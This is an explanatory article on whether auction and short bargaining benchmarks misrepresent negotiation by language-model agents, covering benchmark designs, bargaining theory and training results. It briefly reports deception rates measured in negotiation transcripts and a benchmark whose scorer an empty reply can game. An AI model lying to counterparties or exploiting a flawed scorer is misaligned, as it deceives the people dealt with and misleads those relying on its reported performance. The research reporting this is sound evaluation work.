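# Do auction and short bargaining benchmarks misrepresent negotiation by language-model agents?

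## What is the complaint about negotiation tests for language models?

A language-model agent is an AI system that produces text and can take actions such as sending messages, running other software or placing orders. Firms and researchers have begun to let these agents buy, sell and haggle for a person or company, called the agent's principal. Researchers test how well an agent does this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a negotiation benchmark, simulated buyers and sellers trade with each other and a program calculates what each one gained.

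Many of these benchmarks ask the agent only for a bid, or for a price and a few counteroffers. Liu, Gu and Song (2026) object in *AgenticPay* that such tests leave out key properties of real transactions. How much that matters depends on what a negotiation consists of and what one wants to learn from the test.

### One bicycle, three tests

Suppose a buyer will pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and the seller will take no less than $60. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each will accept. Any price from $60 to $100 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, and economists call this interval the bargaining range.

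At $75 the buyer pays $25 less than the most they would have paid, and the seller gets $15 more than the least they would have taken. These gains are their surpluses, and they add up to a joint surplus of $40. The price cancels out of the sum, (100 − p) + (p − 60) = 40, so haggling over price alone only changes how the $40 is split. At $75 the buyer gets 62.5% and the seller 37.5%.

Joint surplus is a poor score on its own because the price cancels out even when it falls outside the range acceptable to both parties. At $110 the two parties still gain $40 between them, but the buyer loses $10 and the seller gains $50. A buyer's agent that agrees to $110 has failed its principal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) assigns such a deal a value of minus infinity in its formal model.

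If the buyer's maximum is only $50, the range is empty, any sale leaves the pair $10 worse off combined, and the right outcome is no deal. So the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, should be high when a range exists and zero when it doesn't. A deal rate that pools the two cases can't be interpreted. Bergemann and colleagues used 400 product listings with a range and 200 without, and reported the two groups separately.

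Reservation prices often come from outside options, meaning what a party can get elsewhere if the talks fail. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises, measures every gain against the party's outside option. If a shop offers the bicycle's owner $70, the owner's minimum rises to $70 and the range shrinks from $40 to $30. The owner's surplus from a sale at $75 drops from $15 to $5.

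A researcher could turn this sale into a sealed-bid auction. The seller sets a minimum of $60, and two rival bidders have limits of $80 and $70. Under second-price rules, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding their true limit. The buyer bids $100, wins, and pays $80. The test records one bid per agent and compares it with the theoretically best bid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, scored five models this way, taking the average gap between actual and theoretical bids as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. A bid of $90 for the bicycle would count as a $10 error, even though it would also win at a price of $80. The record contains no offers, replies or arguments, but it does include a limit that the rivals cannot see, so an auction can still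 involve private information (facts that one party knows and the others don't).

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is simpler still. The seller names $85, and the buyer says yes or no. This tests little more than whether the buyer's agent can compare $85 with its $100 limit. The seller's agent has a harder decision, because $85 earns $25 from this buyer but nothing from one whose limit is $80. That second buyer would have paid $70 but can't make a counteroffer, so the test records only the $85 price and the refusal.

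In a multi-round conversation, the seller might ask $120 for a bicycle, hear an offer of $55, mention that somebody else is coming to look at it this evening, and lower the price to $96. A few messages later they settle at $75. A test with this format can record each side's opening offer, how fast each side conceded, how long the talks took and what the parties told each other. Bergemann and colleagues divide the seller's first offer by the seller's minimum, which here is $120/$60, or 2. They measure a concession as a share of the gap between the seller's current price and minimum, which here is $24/$60, or 40%.

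Delay can also reduce the value of a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bargaining, uses one measure of efficiency that ignores delay and another that penalises it. If each round after the first destroyed a tenth of the remaining value, a bicycle deal struck in round five would be worth the full $40 on the first measure and about $26 on the second.

The richer record is harder to score. A buyer who writes that a similar bicycle went for $70 last week could be making an offer, giving a hint or commenting on the market. Bergemann and colleagues think this ambiguity makes automatic scoring unworkable at scale. In their simulator, agents make binding offers through a formal command and send messages through a separate one. The messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and bind nobody. They can also be false, so a visitor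 mentioned as expected this evening may not exist.

### The complaint of February 2026

In the introduction to the first version of *AgenticPay* (February 2026), Liu and colleagues complain that "economic interaction is often simplified to numeric auctions or short-horizon bargaining". In a numeric auction benchmark, agents affect the outcome only by submitting bids. The horizon is the number of rounds after which a negotiation ends without a deal. Liu and colleagues say this simplification leaves out reservation prices that the other side cannot see, bargaining over several rounds, differences between products, and competition between buyers or between sellers.

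Each omission would change the bicycle sale. A seller who could see the buyer's $100 limit would ask for $99 and wait. Without further rounds, neither side could learn from the other's refusals. If the seller also had a newer bicycle, the buyer would have to decide which one to haggle over, and the two sides might agree to switch to the other. If a neighbour offered an identical bicycle for $70, the buyer would have no reason to pay more than $70 for this one. The range of possible prices would then be $60 to $70 instead of $60 to $100.

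The paper cites three examples of the simplified approach: an auction test by Chen and colleagues (2023), work on haggling dialogues by He and colleagues (2018) and a self-play bargaining study by Fu and colleagues (2023). Checking whether all four omissions apply to all three would require reading those works.

The introduction does not say how few rounds make a horizon short. *PieArena* allows six rounds, the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues ten, and *AgenticPay* twenty, so they differ in degree. Liu and colleagues also conclude less than the complaint might suggest. They write that it "remains unclear" how well current models negotiate in varied markets, which does not imply that existing scores are wrong. A test that leaves out a great deal can still predict performance on the parts it omits, provided that the agents that do well on the test also do well on those parts.

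### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Psychologists met this problem long ago in testing things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they discuss it in terms of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so negotiation tests would not be unusual if their justification were thin.

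Content validity, one component of construct validity, is whether a test's tasks cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. The four omissions are a complaint about content validity, and how serious they are depends on what the test is said to measure. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for grade-school maths, but want more clarity where people read its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, a sealed-bid auction can be a good test of bidding, but the omissions become a problem when people read its score as a measure of negotiation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, says that people care whether a system can do mathematics, and hardly at all about its score on a particular set of problems.

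*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that it measures only part of an ability, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the score. The complaint about auctions and short haggling is entirely about underrepresentation. But a long conversational test is more prone to irrelevant variance, because an agent that bargains well may still lose points for getting a required output format wrong. Adding realism can therefore reduce the first problem while worsening the second, which is a point in favor of simple tests.

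### Three meanings of "misrepresent"

The complaint that a simple test misrepresents negotiation could mean that its scores are too high or too low, that it ranks models in the wrong order, or that some kinds of failure cannot appear in it. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose three agents capture 70%, 60% and 50% of the joint surplus in a simple test, and 50%, 40% and 30% in a realistic one. The simple test's scores are too high for all three, but someone using it to choose an agent would still pick the best one. A simple test could also give accurate scores and the right ranking but be unable to show that the best agent lies.

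Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that flaws in agent benchmarks can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In one airline customer-service benchmark, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counts an empty reply to them as a success. A program that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. Negotiation tests are prone to similar errors. If every pair in a benchmark has a bargaining range, an agent can get a perfect deal rate by accepting every offer. An agent that always walks away will also be right whenever no range exists.

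To show that a negotiation test scores agents too high or too low, a researcher would have to run the same agents in the simple test and in the fuller setting, and score both on one scale. Share of joint surplus would work as the scale if both settings involved bargaining, but not for comparing bargaining with the auction measure of Shah and colleagues, because a 10% bidding error and a 62.5% share of the surplus have no common unit.

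A claim that models rank in the same order in two settings doesn't need a common scale, but it does need a good number of models ranked in both. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark built from synthetic library records, is a careful example. It compared its rankings of 24 models with rankings on two natural collections. Rankings counted as agreeing only if the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.6 with a lower bound above zero. At least three of four versions of the task had to pass against both collections, and all four did. The rule was fixed before most of the testing.

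A more elaborate negotiation benchmark would not necessarily rank models more usefully. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ranked 23 models on commonsense tests and again on eight tasks that call for commonsense. The tests were consistently good predictors of performance on only a few of the eight tasks. Revised versions of the tests, meant to fix known flaws, ranked the models in mostly the same order and predicted no better.

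There may be no single correct ranking of models as negotiators. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second in both roles, but DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller. The rank correlation between the buyer and seller tables works out to 0.7. Random orderings of five models would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time, so a comparison of this size is weak evidence for or against a single ranking.

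The claim that simple tests miss some failures needs the least evidence, and it is the claim best supported by pointing out what those tests omit. It requires only a documented failure in a fuller setting and a demonstration that the simple test cannot record it. In the same tournament, for example, when no price could satisfy both sides, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its own minimum in 2.3% of negotiations overall, but in 11.5% of those against o3. This weakness appears mainly under pressure from a strong opponent, and no opponent can push back in a sealed-bid auction.

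Benchmarks that collect only bids also can't measure dishonesty, because they contain no statements to check. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues scored the deals and had the transcripts judged for deception. They report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, compared with single or low double digits for xAI's models. Fuller tests can miss other failures, however. *PieArena* included only models that reliably walked away in a screening case where no deal was possible, so its leaderboard is unlikely to include models that can't.

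## Do the criticised benchmarks leave out what they are said to?

The three works that Liu and colleagues cited all let the parties move more than once, but each leaves something out. The auction test lacks private limits, and the Craigslist dialogues lack rival buyers or sellers. The third work, in which two models haggle over a balloon, lacks private limits, varied goods and rivals. The models in these works date from 2018 and 2023, so their scores are out of date, but later benchmarks still use similar designs.

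### An auction with three bidders

In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), language models bid against each other for ten invented items, with names like Gizmo F and starting prices from $1,000 to $5,000. Each item resells for twice its starting price, but the bidders don't know this. They get an estimate that is 10% too high, so an item that resells for $2,000 appears to be worth $2,200. A bidder who wins it for $2,100 loses $100 despite staying below the estimate, which economists call the winner's curse.

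The resale value is the same for every bidder, and by default the estimate is too. No bidder has a personal limit like the bicycle buyer's $100, so the complaint about private limits is correct here. Despite their varied names, the goods differ only in price.

The auction does have many rounds. An auctioneer program announces the highest bid, and the bidders raise it or drop out until one is left. The smallest raise is a tenth of the starting price, so an item's price can go up twelve times before it reaches the estimate. The ten items come up one after another. Their starting prices add up to $30,000, so a bidder with the smaller of the two budgets, $20,000, has to choose among them.

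It also has competition, since the model Chen and colleagues are testing faces OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo in every standard contest. Only the buyers compete, because the auctioneer follows fixed rules and can't haggle.

Each model writes a plan before the auction, gives reasons before every bid and revises the plan after every item. But rivals see only the bids, so this is still a numeric auction benchmark. The text does help explain bad decisions. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had $15,000 left when it dropped out of the bidding for an item with a starting price of $5,000 and an estimated value of $11,000. It wrote that it didn't have enough money to compete.

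A bidder's profit on an item is the resale value minus the price. Chen and colleagues turned total profits into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games. A simple program that always made the smallest raise allowed, up to a fixed number of bids per item, outscored most of the models in most settings. Human players earned more than GPT-4 Turbo when the items came up in order of price (an average of $10,863 against $7,525 when the cheapest came first). In random order, GPT-4 Turbo earned more, $8,713 against $7,238. Only four people played, so this comparison is weak evidence.

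### Real listings on Craigslist

For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected 6,682 conversations in which paid online workers haggled over listings from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. The 1,402 listings covered housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics, and about four in five had photos. Both workers saw the asking price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. They wrote freely, one message at a time, until they agreed or one of them quit. Conversations averaged 9.2 turns.

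So the Craigslist data already contain varied goods, many turns and some private information, and "short-horizon" describes them poorly. In the revised version of *AgenticPay*, negotiations lasted 3.2 to 6.6 rounds on average, depending on the model. If a round is one message from each side, that is about 6 to 13 messages, close to the Craigslist average.

However, a target is the price the buyer hopes to pay, not a reservation price, since the buyer is free to pay more. For some of their bots, He and colleagues did set a worst acceptable price, using the asking price for buyers and 70% of it for sellers. These limits always leave a bargaining range, and the buyer's limit is a number both sides can see. Read strictly, the complaint about hidden reservation prices therefore applies to this work too.

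The scores depend only on price, although the conversations also cover extras such as delivery. In one conversation, a seller asks $275 for a ten-year-old television and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer suggests $150, the seller comes down to $245 and offers free delivery, and they settle on $225 with delivery included. A buyer scores 1 at the target price, a seller scores 1 at the asking price, and both score 0 halfway between, at $233.50. Scores change linearly with price, so at $225 the buyer gets (233.5 − 225)/41.5, or about 0.2, and the seller gets −0.2, with or without the free delivery. Because the two scores always add up to zero, no extra can raise both, even though He and colleagues encouraged the workers to negotiate over extras.

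They also had people haggle with nine bots, all far simpler than current language models. Two bots trained to maximise their own score averaged 1, meaning they typically got their ideal price when they made a deal. But they made a deal in only 31% and 22% of conversations, compared with 91% for pairs of people. These two bots had been trained against a simulated partner that tended to give in after a few turns, whereas real people got annoyed. Anyone looking only at the prices of completed deals would have picked them as the best negotiators.

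The most human-like bot learned from the dialogues what kind of move to make next, but set the price by a fixed rule that split the difference between the two sides' current proposals. It made deals in 75% of conversations and scored 0.23, better than the human average of −0.07.

### One balloon

*Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023) fits the complaint most closely. One model tries to sell a balloon to another. The seller always opens at $20 and the buyer always replies with $10, and then they talk freely until they agree or give up. The instructions tell the seller to aim for a high price and the buyer for a low one, but give neither a reservation price. In one game the seller objects that $15 "does not even cover my costs", although the game doesn't specify any costs.

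Even here the horizon is longer than it looks, because Fu and colleagues use "round" to mean a whole game. After each game a critic, another copy of the same model, suggests three improvements to one of the players. The two players then play again, up to five times, and the opponent starts afresh each time. The word "self-play" in the paper's title is also slightly misleading, because it normally means testing a model against copies of itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the opponent throughout, so most of these games are cross-play, in which a model is tested against other models.

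Fu and colleagues score the price of the deal and the deal rate. After one set of suggestions, Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic, raised its average selling price over 500 games from $15.40 to $16.98. In a longer series of games, sellers who got higher prices also lost more deals. Without reservation prices, nobody can tell whether the higher prices made up for the lost deals. A seller should refuse $15 if its minimum is $16, but should probably accept if its minimum is $5.

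### Older tests with hidden preferences

Private information was common in negotiation research before 2025. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), two people chat to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each person's values for the whole pool add up to 10 points, and neither can see the other's values. After ten turns they may give up, in which case both score zero. There is no price, so they negotiate only over who gets what. In CaSiNo, a collection of dialogues that Chawla and colleagues published in 2021, two campers divide food, water and firewood, and each has private priorities.

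*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary commerce. It treats bargaining as a game in which each side lacks information about the other, and uses products with real price histories collected from Amazon. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reuses the data and reports 930 products, each with a description, a list price, a cost for the seller and a budget for the buyer. One is an artificial Christmas tree with a list price of $469.99 and a lowest recorded price of $174.99. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) also reuses the benchmark, and scores a buyer by deal rate, profit and share of the surplus.

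Xia and colleagues found that buying was much harder for the models than selling, and that larger models weren't much better buyers. When a simple program chose the buyer's offers and the model only put them into words, the buyer's deal rate rose from 26.67% to 88.88%, and profits rose about tenfold. So the models' main weakness was in choosing numbers. That counts in favor of simple tests, since a test made up only of numbers could have found the same weakness.

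The test in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) is almost the reverse of the balloon game, with hidden limits on both sides but no free text. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra take turns haggling over one unnamed item, with no stated limit on rounds. The abstract describes negotiation as "carried out in natural language", but a message can only be an offer, a counteroffer, an acceptance, a rejection of the price, or an end to the conversation. The models explain their strategy in words before each move, but the software removes the explanation before passing the move on.

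Deng and colleagues tested every combination of ten seller costs and ten buyer values from $1,000 to $1,900, with ten conversations for each. In 45 of the 100 combinations, the cost is higher than the value, so there is no bargaining range. The models traded in about 92% of conversations when the buyer's value was higher than the seller's cost, and in about 5% when no mutually beneficial deal was possible. Fu and colleagues couldn't have measured either figure, because their balloon game gives neither side a limit, so no deal in it can be wrong. Hidden limits are a separate feature from free conversation, and they matter more for judging whether an agent should have agreed.

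### Tests that fit the complaint better

Some newer tests are simpler than the three that Liu and colleagues cited. *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a one-shot ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both normally get nothing if the other refuses. But it also includes an open-ended bargaining game, and its abstract criticises static benchmarks for missing the back-and-forth of negotiation. This criticism was therefore published some months before *AgenticPay*.

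*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) shows that sealed-bid tests are still in use and still informative, since they can reveal a bidding mistake without any conversation. It collected 14,073 written plans from models bidding in sealed second-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid slightly below one's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense if the winner pays their own bid, but not under second-price rules. In the bicycle auction, a buyer with a $100 limit who bids $90 will lose to a rival who bids $95, when a bid of $100 would have won the bicycle for $95, a gain of $5.

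Some researchers have made roughly the opposite complaint. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) objects that in dialogue benchmarks, ability shows up in messages instead of prices, and the parties' valuations stay fixed. Its own test is an auction over several attributes in which preferences suddenly change. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compare people and four models in both natural-language and numeric-offer bargaining.

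### The benchmarks side by side

The first seven rows of this table are from before 2025, and the last four are from 2026.

| Benchmark | Private limits or values | Several rounds | Varied goods | Non-price terms | More than two parties | Free text between parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deal or No Deal?* | Yes, values | Yes, 6.6 turns on average | Three types | Yes, no price at all | No | Yes |
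| He and colleagues (Craigslist) | Buyer's target only | Yes, 9.2 turns on average | Yes, 1,402 listings | Discussed but not scored | No | Yes |
| CaSiNo | Yes, priorities | Yes | Three types | Yes, no price at all | No | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues (balloon) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues (auction) | No | Yes, rounds of bids | In price only | No | Yes, rival buyers | No |
| Xia and colleagues (Amazon prices) | Yes | Yes | Yes, 930 products | No | No | Yes |
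| Deng and colleagues | Yes | Yes, no stated limit | No | No | No | No, five fixed forms |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Yes | Yes, up to 10 | Yes, 600 listings | No | No | Yes |
| *Engineering Simplicity* (sealed bids) | Yes, values | No | No | No | Yes, rival bidders | No |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | Yes | Yes | Yes, 930 products | No | Yes, rival buyers | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (*AgenticPay*, revised) | Yes | Yes, up to 20 | Yes, with images | Yes | Yes, rival buyers and sellers | Yes |

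Repeated rounds are the most common feature in the table, so "short-horizon" is the weakest part of the complaint. Rivals are the least common feature in the older rows, where only the auction has them. Some of the tests from before 2025 scored non-price terms, but none of those included prices.

The rows also show that researchers can fill a gap in a benchmark by reusing its data. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) takes the 930 Amazon products that Xia and colleagues used for bargaining between one buyer and one seller, and places them in markets with several buyers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses those products' price histories to set the seller's reservation price, and can do the same with another firm's catalogue.

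### How the claim changed

In the abstract of the *AgenticPay* version listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, Liu and colleagues write that existing benchmarks "lack principled settings for evaluating language-mediated economic interaction among multiple agents". The abstract of their November 2026 revision, retitled *From Chats to Markets*, says only that benchmarks "rarely combine multimodal product grounding, multi-issue bargaining, and competitive multi-agent markets". This means that few tests have product images, terms besides price and rival traders all at once.

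In the revision, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had covered bargaining over several issues and among several parties. They cite *Deal or No Deal?*, CaSiNo, LLM-Deliberation (a negotiation game for several parties) and Magentic Marketplace (a simulated market for agents). The abstract's list of what is missing no longer includes hidden reservation prices or repeated rounds, two of the four omissions named in the February introduction, but adds product images. Images have a partial precedent in the Craigslist study, where the workers saw photos but the bots worked from text.

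The November claim is consistent with the table, where only *AgenticPay* has every feature. The table doesn't cover the whole field, however, and "rarely" allows for exceptions. The claim is a much weaker criticism than the one from February, because almost any new benchmark combines some features that earlier ones kept apart. This undermines the earlier scores only if agents that handle hidden limits, extra terms and rivals well separately do badly when they face them together.

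The February claim about the three cited works is mostly wrong about rounds, wrong about goods on Craigslist and wrong about competition in the auction. It is most accurate about reservation prices, since none of the three gives both sides a private worst price. The Craigslist scoring always leaves a range of prices at which both sides do at least as well as with no deal, and the balloon game has no limits that a price could violate, so neither haggling test can present an agent with a negotiation it ought to abandon. The numeric auction test is closer to real bargaining on this point than the two conversational ones, because a bidder who keeps going past an item's resale value loses money and so ought sometimes to drop out.

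## What changes when each side's limits are hidden?

When neither side can see the other's reservation price, two skilled bargainers will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both, because each gains by acting as if its limit were tighter than it is, and both may overdo it. Economists calculated the resulting loss in 1983, and their results imply that even a perfect agent should be expected to score below the maximum.

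### Two sealed bids

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a very simple version in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer's reservation price is a value v, and the seller's is a cost c. Each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and each party knows only its own. The buyer writes down a bid while the seller writes down an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale and no second attempt.

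A buyer does better by bidding below its full value, because a higher bid also raises the price. If a buyer with value v raises its bid b slightly, it trades with a few more sellers, whose asks were just above b, and gains v − b from each. But it also pays half of the increase in every trade it would have made anyway. At the best bid, these two effects cancel out.

The point where the two effects cancel depends on how sellers ask. If a seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, and a bid of b meets every ask from 1/4 to b. The effects then cancel when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning for a seller who faces this buyer gives an ask of 2c/3 + 1/4. So neither party can do better by changing its strategy alone, which economists call an equilibrium.

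The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. On a scale from $0 to $100, the bicycle buyer with a $100 limit bids $75, the seller with a $60 minimum asks $65, and they trade at $70. A buyer with an $80 limit bids only $61.67, which is below the $65 ask, so they don't trade, although any price from $60 to $80 would have suited both.

To find the average loss, let x be the gap v − c. Larger gaps are rarer, with a density of 1 − x, so trading whenever v exceeds c would yield an average surplus of

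∫ x(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 = 1/6.

Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64, the surplus that the two bidders realise, which is about 84% of what was possible. The value exceeds the cost in half of all pairs, but it does so by at least 1/4 in only 9/32 of all pairs, so just 56% of the pairs with a bargaining range make a deal. The bidders lose a much larger share of deals than of surplus because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

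### Why better rules don't solve this

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no other protocol can avoid these failures. Their theorem is about the sale of one item. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges, so it isn't certain in advance that a sale is worthwhile. Each party knows only its own number, cares only about its own expected gain, and may refuse to take part. Nobody outside the sale puts money in. Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost.

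The theorem does not hold if some of its conditions are not met. If everybody knew that the buyer would pay at least $80 and the seller would accept $70, a fixed price of $75 would produce a sale every time. A platform could also make honesty each side's best strategy by charging the buyer the seller's stated minimum and paying the seller the buyer's stated maximum. But for the bicycle it would collect $60 and pay out $100, and would have to cover the $40 difference itself.

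Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when the buyer's value and the seller's cost are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, no protocol yields a higher expected gain from trade than the 9/64 from the two sealed bids. That maximum also applies to long conversations if both parties bargain as well as they can for themselves.

Two agents that bid their true limits would beat the ceiling and realise the full 1/6, but this would be bad for their principals. Against a seller who follows the equilibrium strategy, a buyer with a $100 limit gains $28.13 on average by bidding $75, and only $20.83 by bidding $100. So if a pair of agents captures all the joint surplus, at least one of them may be a poor negotiator. This is a particular problem in self-play, where a model that bids too close to its true limit faces an opponent that does the same.

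Some failed deals are therefore rational, so neither deal rate nor surplus should be judged against 100%. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's setting, perfect bargainers would score 56% on a benchmark that measures the share of feasible deals that close. The model could also serve as a purely numeric test of bargaining with hidden limits. A researcher could give each agent a random limit, tell it how the other side's limit was chosen, ask it for a single bid, and compare the bids with those in equilibrium.

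### How much failure is excusable in practice

The right standard for judging agents depends on how a benchmark sets each side's limits. For a Craigslist item listed at $200, the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues draws the seller's minimum evenly from $60 to $90 and the buyer's maximum evenly from $40 to $210. A fixed price of $90 would suit every seller and all but the lowest-value buyers. It would produce a deal in 89% of the cases with a bargaining range and realise about 98% of the possible surplus. The unavoidable loss under the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem is therefore at most about 2% here, compared with 16% in the 1983 example.

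Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as context for their finding that even the best agents leave some gains unrealised, but it explains very little of that shortfall for an item like this one. The agents have a harder task than the theorem assumes, because they see an item's past prices but not the ranges from which the simulator draws the limits. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, missed about 10% of feasible deals even when its limit was in the top fifth, where it had the most room to bargain and a rational bidder would rarely fail.

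Agents didn't have to concede more to close more deals. OpenAI's o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles (98.0% as a buyer and 95.6% as a seller) and also took the largest share of the surplus in its completed deals (47.2% as a buyer and 77.0% as a seller). As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and had both the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%).

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum on average, compared with about twice for the other four models, and then made larger concessions. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which the seller uses a series of offers to find out how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against a copy of itself. A seller that could see the buyer's limit would have nothing to find out, so a test with visible limits couldn't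 measure this skill. However, the prompt advised every agent to open aggressively and taper its concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each model used that advice. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that another prompt instruction, how patient to be, had more influence than anything else on who got the surplus.

When limits are hidden, models differ most when there is little room to bargain. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. The share for o3 stayed between 44% and 50% across all fifths. A benchmark that mostly gave models wide room to bargain would make the two look more alike.

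### Training an agent on the wrong score

How a benchmark scores failed deals matters even more when researchers use the score to train agents. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward.

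Imitation made both models hold out for better prices. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus as a seller against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5% to 60.6%. But the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. In completed deals, it got at most 68% of the surplus in any price bracket. Counting failed deals as zero, it got at most 34%, down from 38% before training. As with the Craigslist bots, this decline would not have been visible from the prices of completed deals alone.

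Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. The larger model's deal rate as a seller went back up to 99.0% and its share of the surplus fell to 40.2%, close to where it had started. The smaller model became worse at refusing bad deals. When it was selling to o3-mini and no price could satisfy both sides, it accepted a price below its minimum in 4% of negotiations before training, 0.25% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

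Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward. Its surplus component was zero both for walking away and for a deal that lost money, and more than zero for a good deal, so it gave the model little incentive to refuse a bad sale. They propose an explicit penalty for violating the reservation price.

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported that Yale University had highlighted a new analysis of bargaining among five leading AI models, but it didn't name the researchers or the models. The analysis is very probably the paper by Bergemann and colleagues and not a successor, since that paper appeared in the discussion series of Yale's Cowles Foundation and the numbers of negotiations and models match. If so, the five "leading" models date from 2025, and a buyer can't use the tournament to learn which of today's models bargains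 best.

### An opponent whose secrets the examiner knows

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from one side's mistakes or the other side's skill. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which every agent bargains with the same computer program. The program has a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules with some randomness turn these into offers, acceptances and walk-aways. A language model puts the program's moves into words but doesn't influence them.

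The agent has to work out the hidden facts from prices and messages, while the evaluator already knows them. After each move, the agent reports its beliefs about those facts. Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no bargaining range. The table shows six of the models and a simple program that gives up 30% of its remaining room with every offer. Surplus and deal rate cover only negotiations with a bargaining range, and a failed deal counts as zero surplus. Belief error averages the agent's errors about price limit, urgency and stance.

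| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus | Belief error (lower is better) | Negotiations with a serious rule violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
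| Fixed 30% concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% | none | 0% |

All the language models closed at least 95% of feasible deals except GPT-4o-mini, an older and much smaller model. A high deal rate is weak evidence of skill, because the fixed program tied for the highest rate but earned little more than half as much surplus as Claude Opus 4.6. Accurate beliefs about an opponent don't guarantee a high surplus, since Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked in the middle of the field on surplus.

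In this test, twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal when no range existed, and the other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one in 0.17% of cases. GPT-4.1 did far worse against o3 in the tournament, but the models in this test are newer, and the program they faced doesn't push as hard as a strong opponent might.

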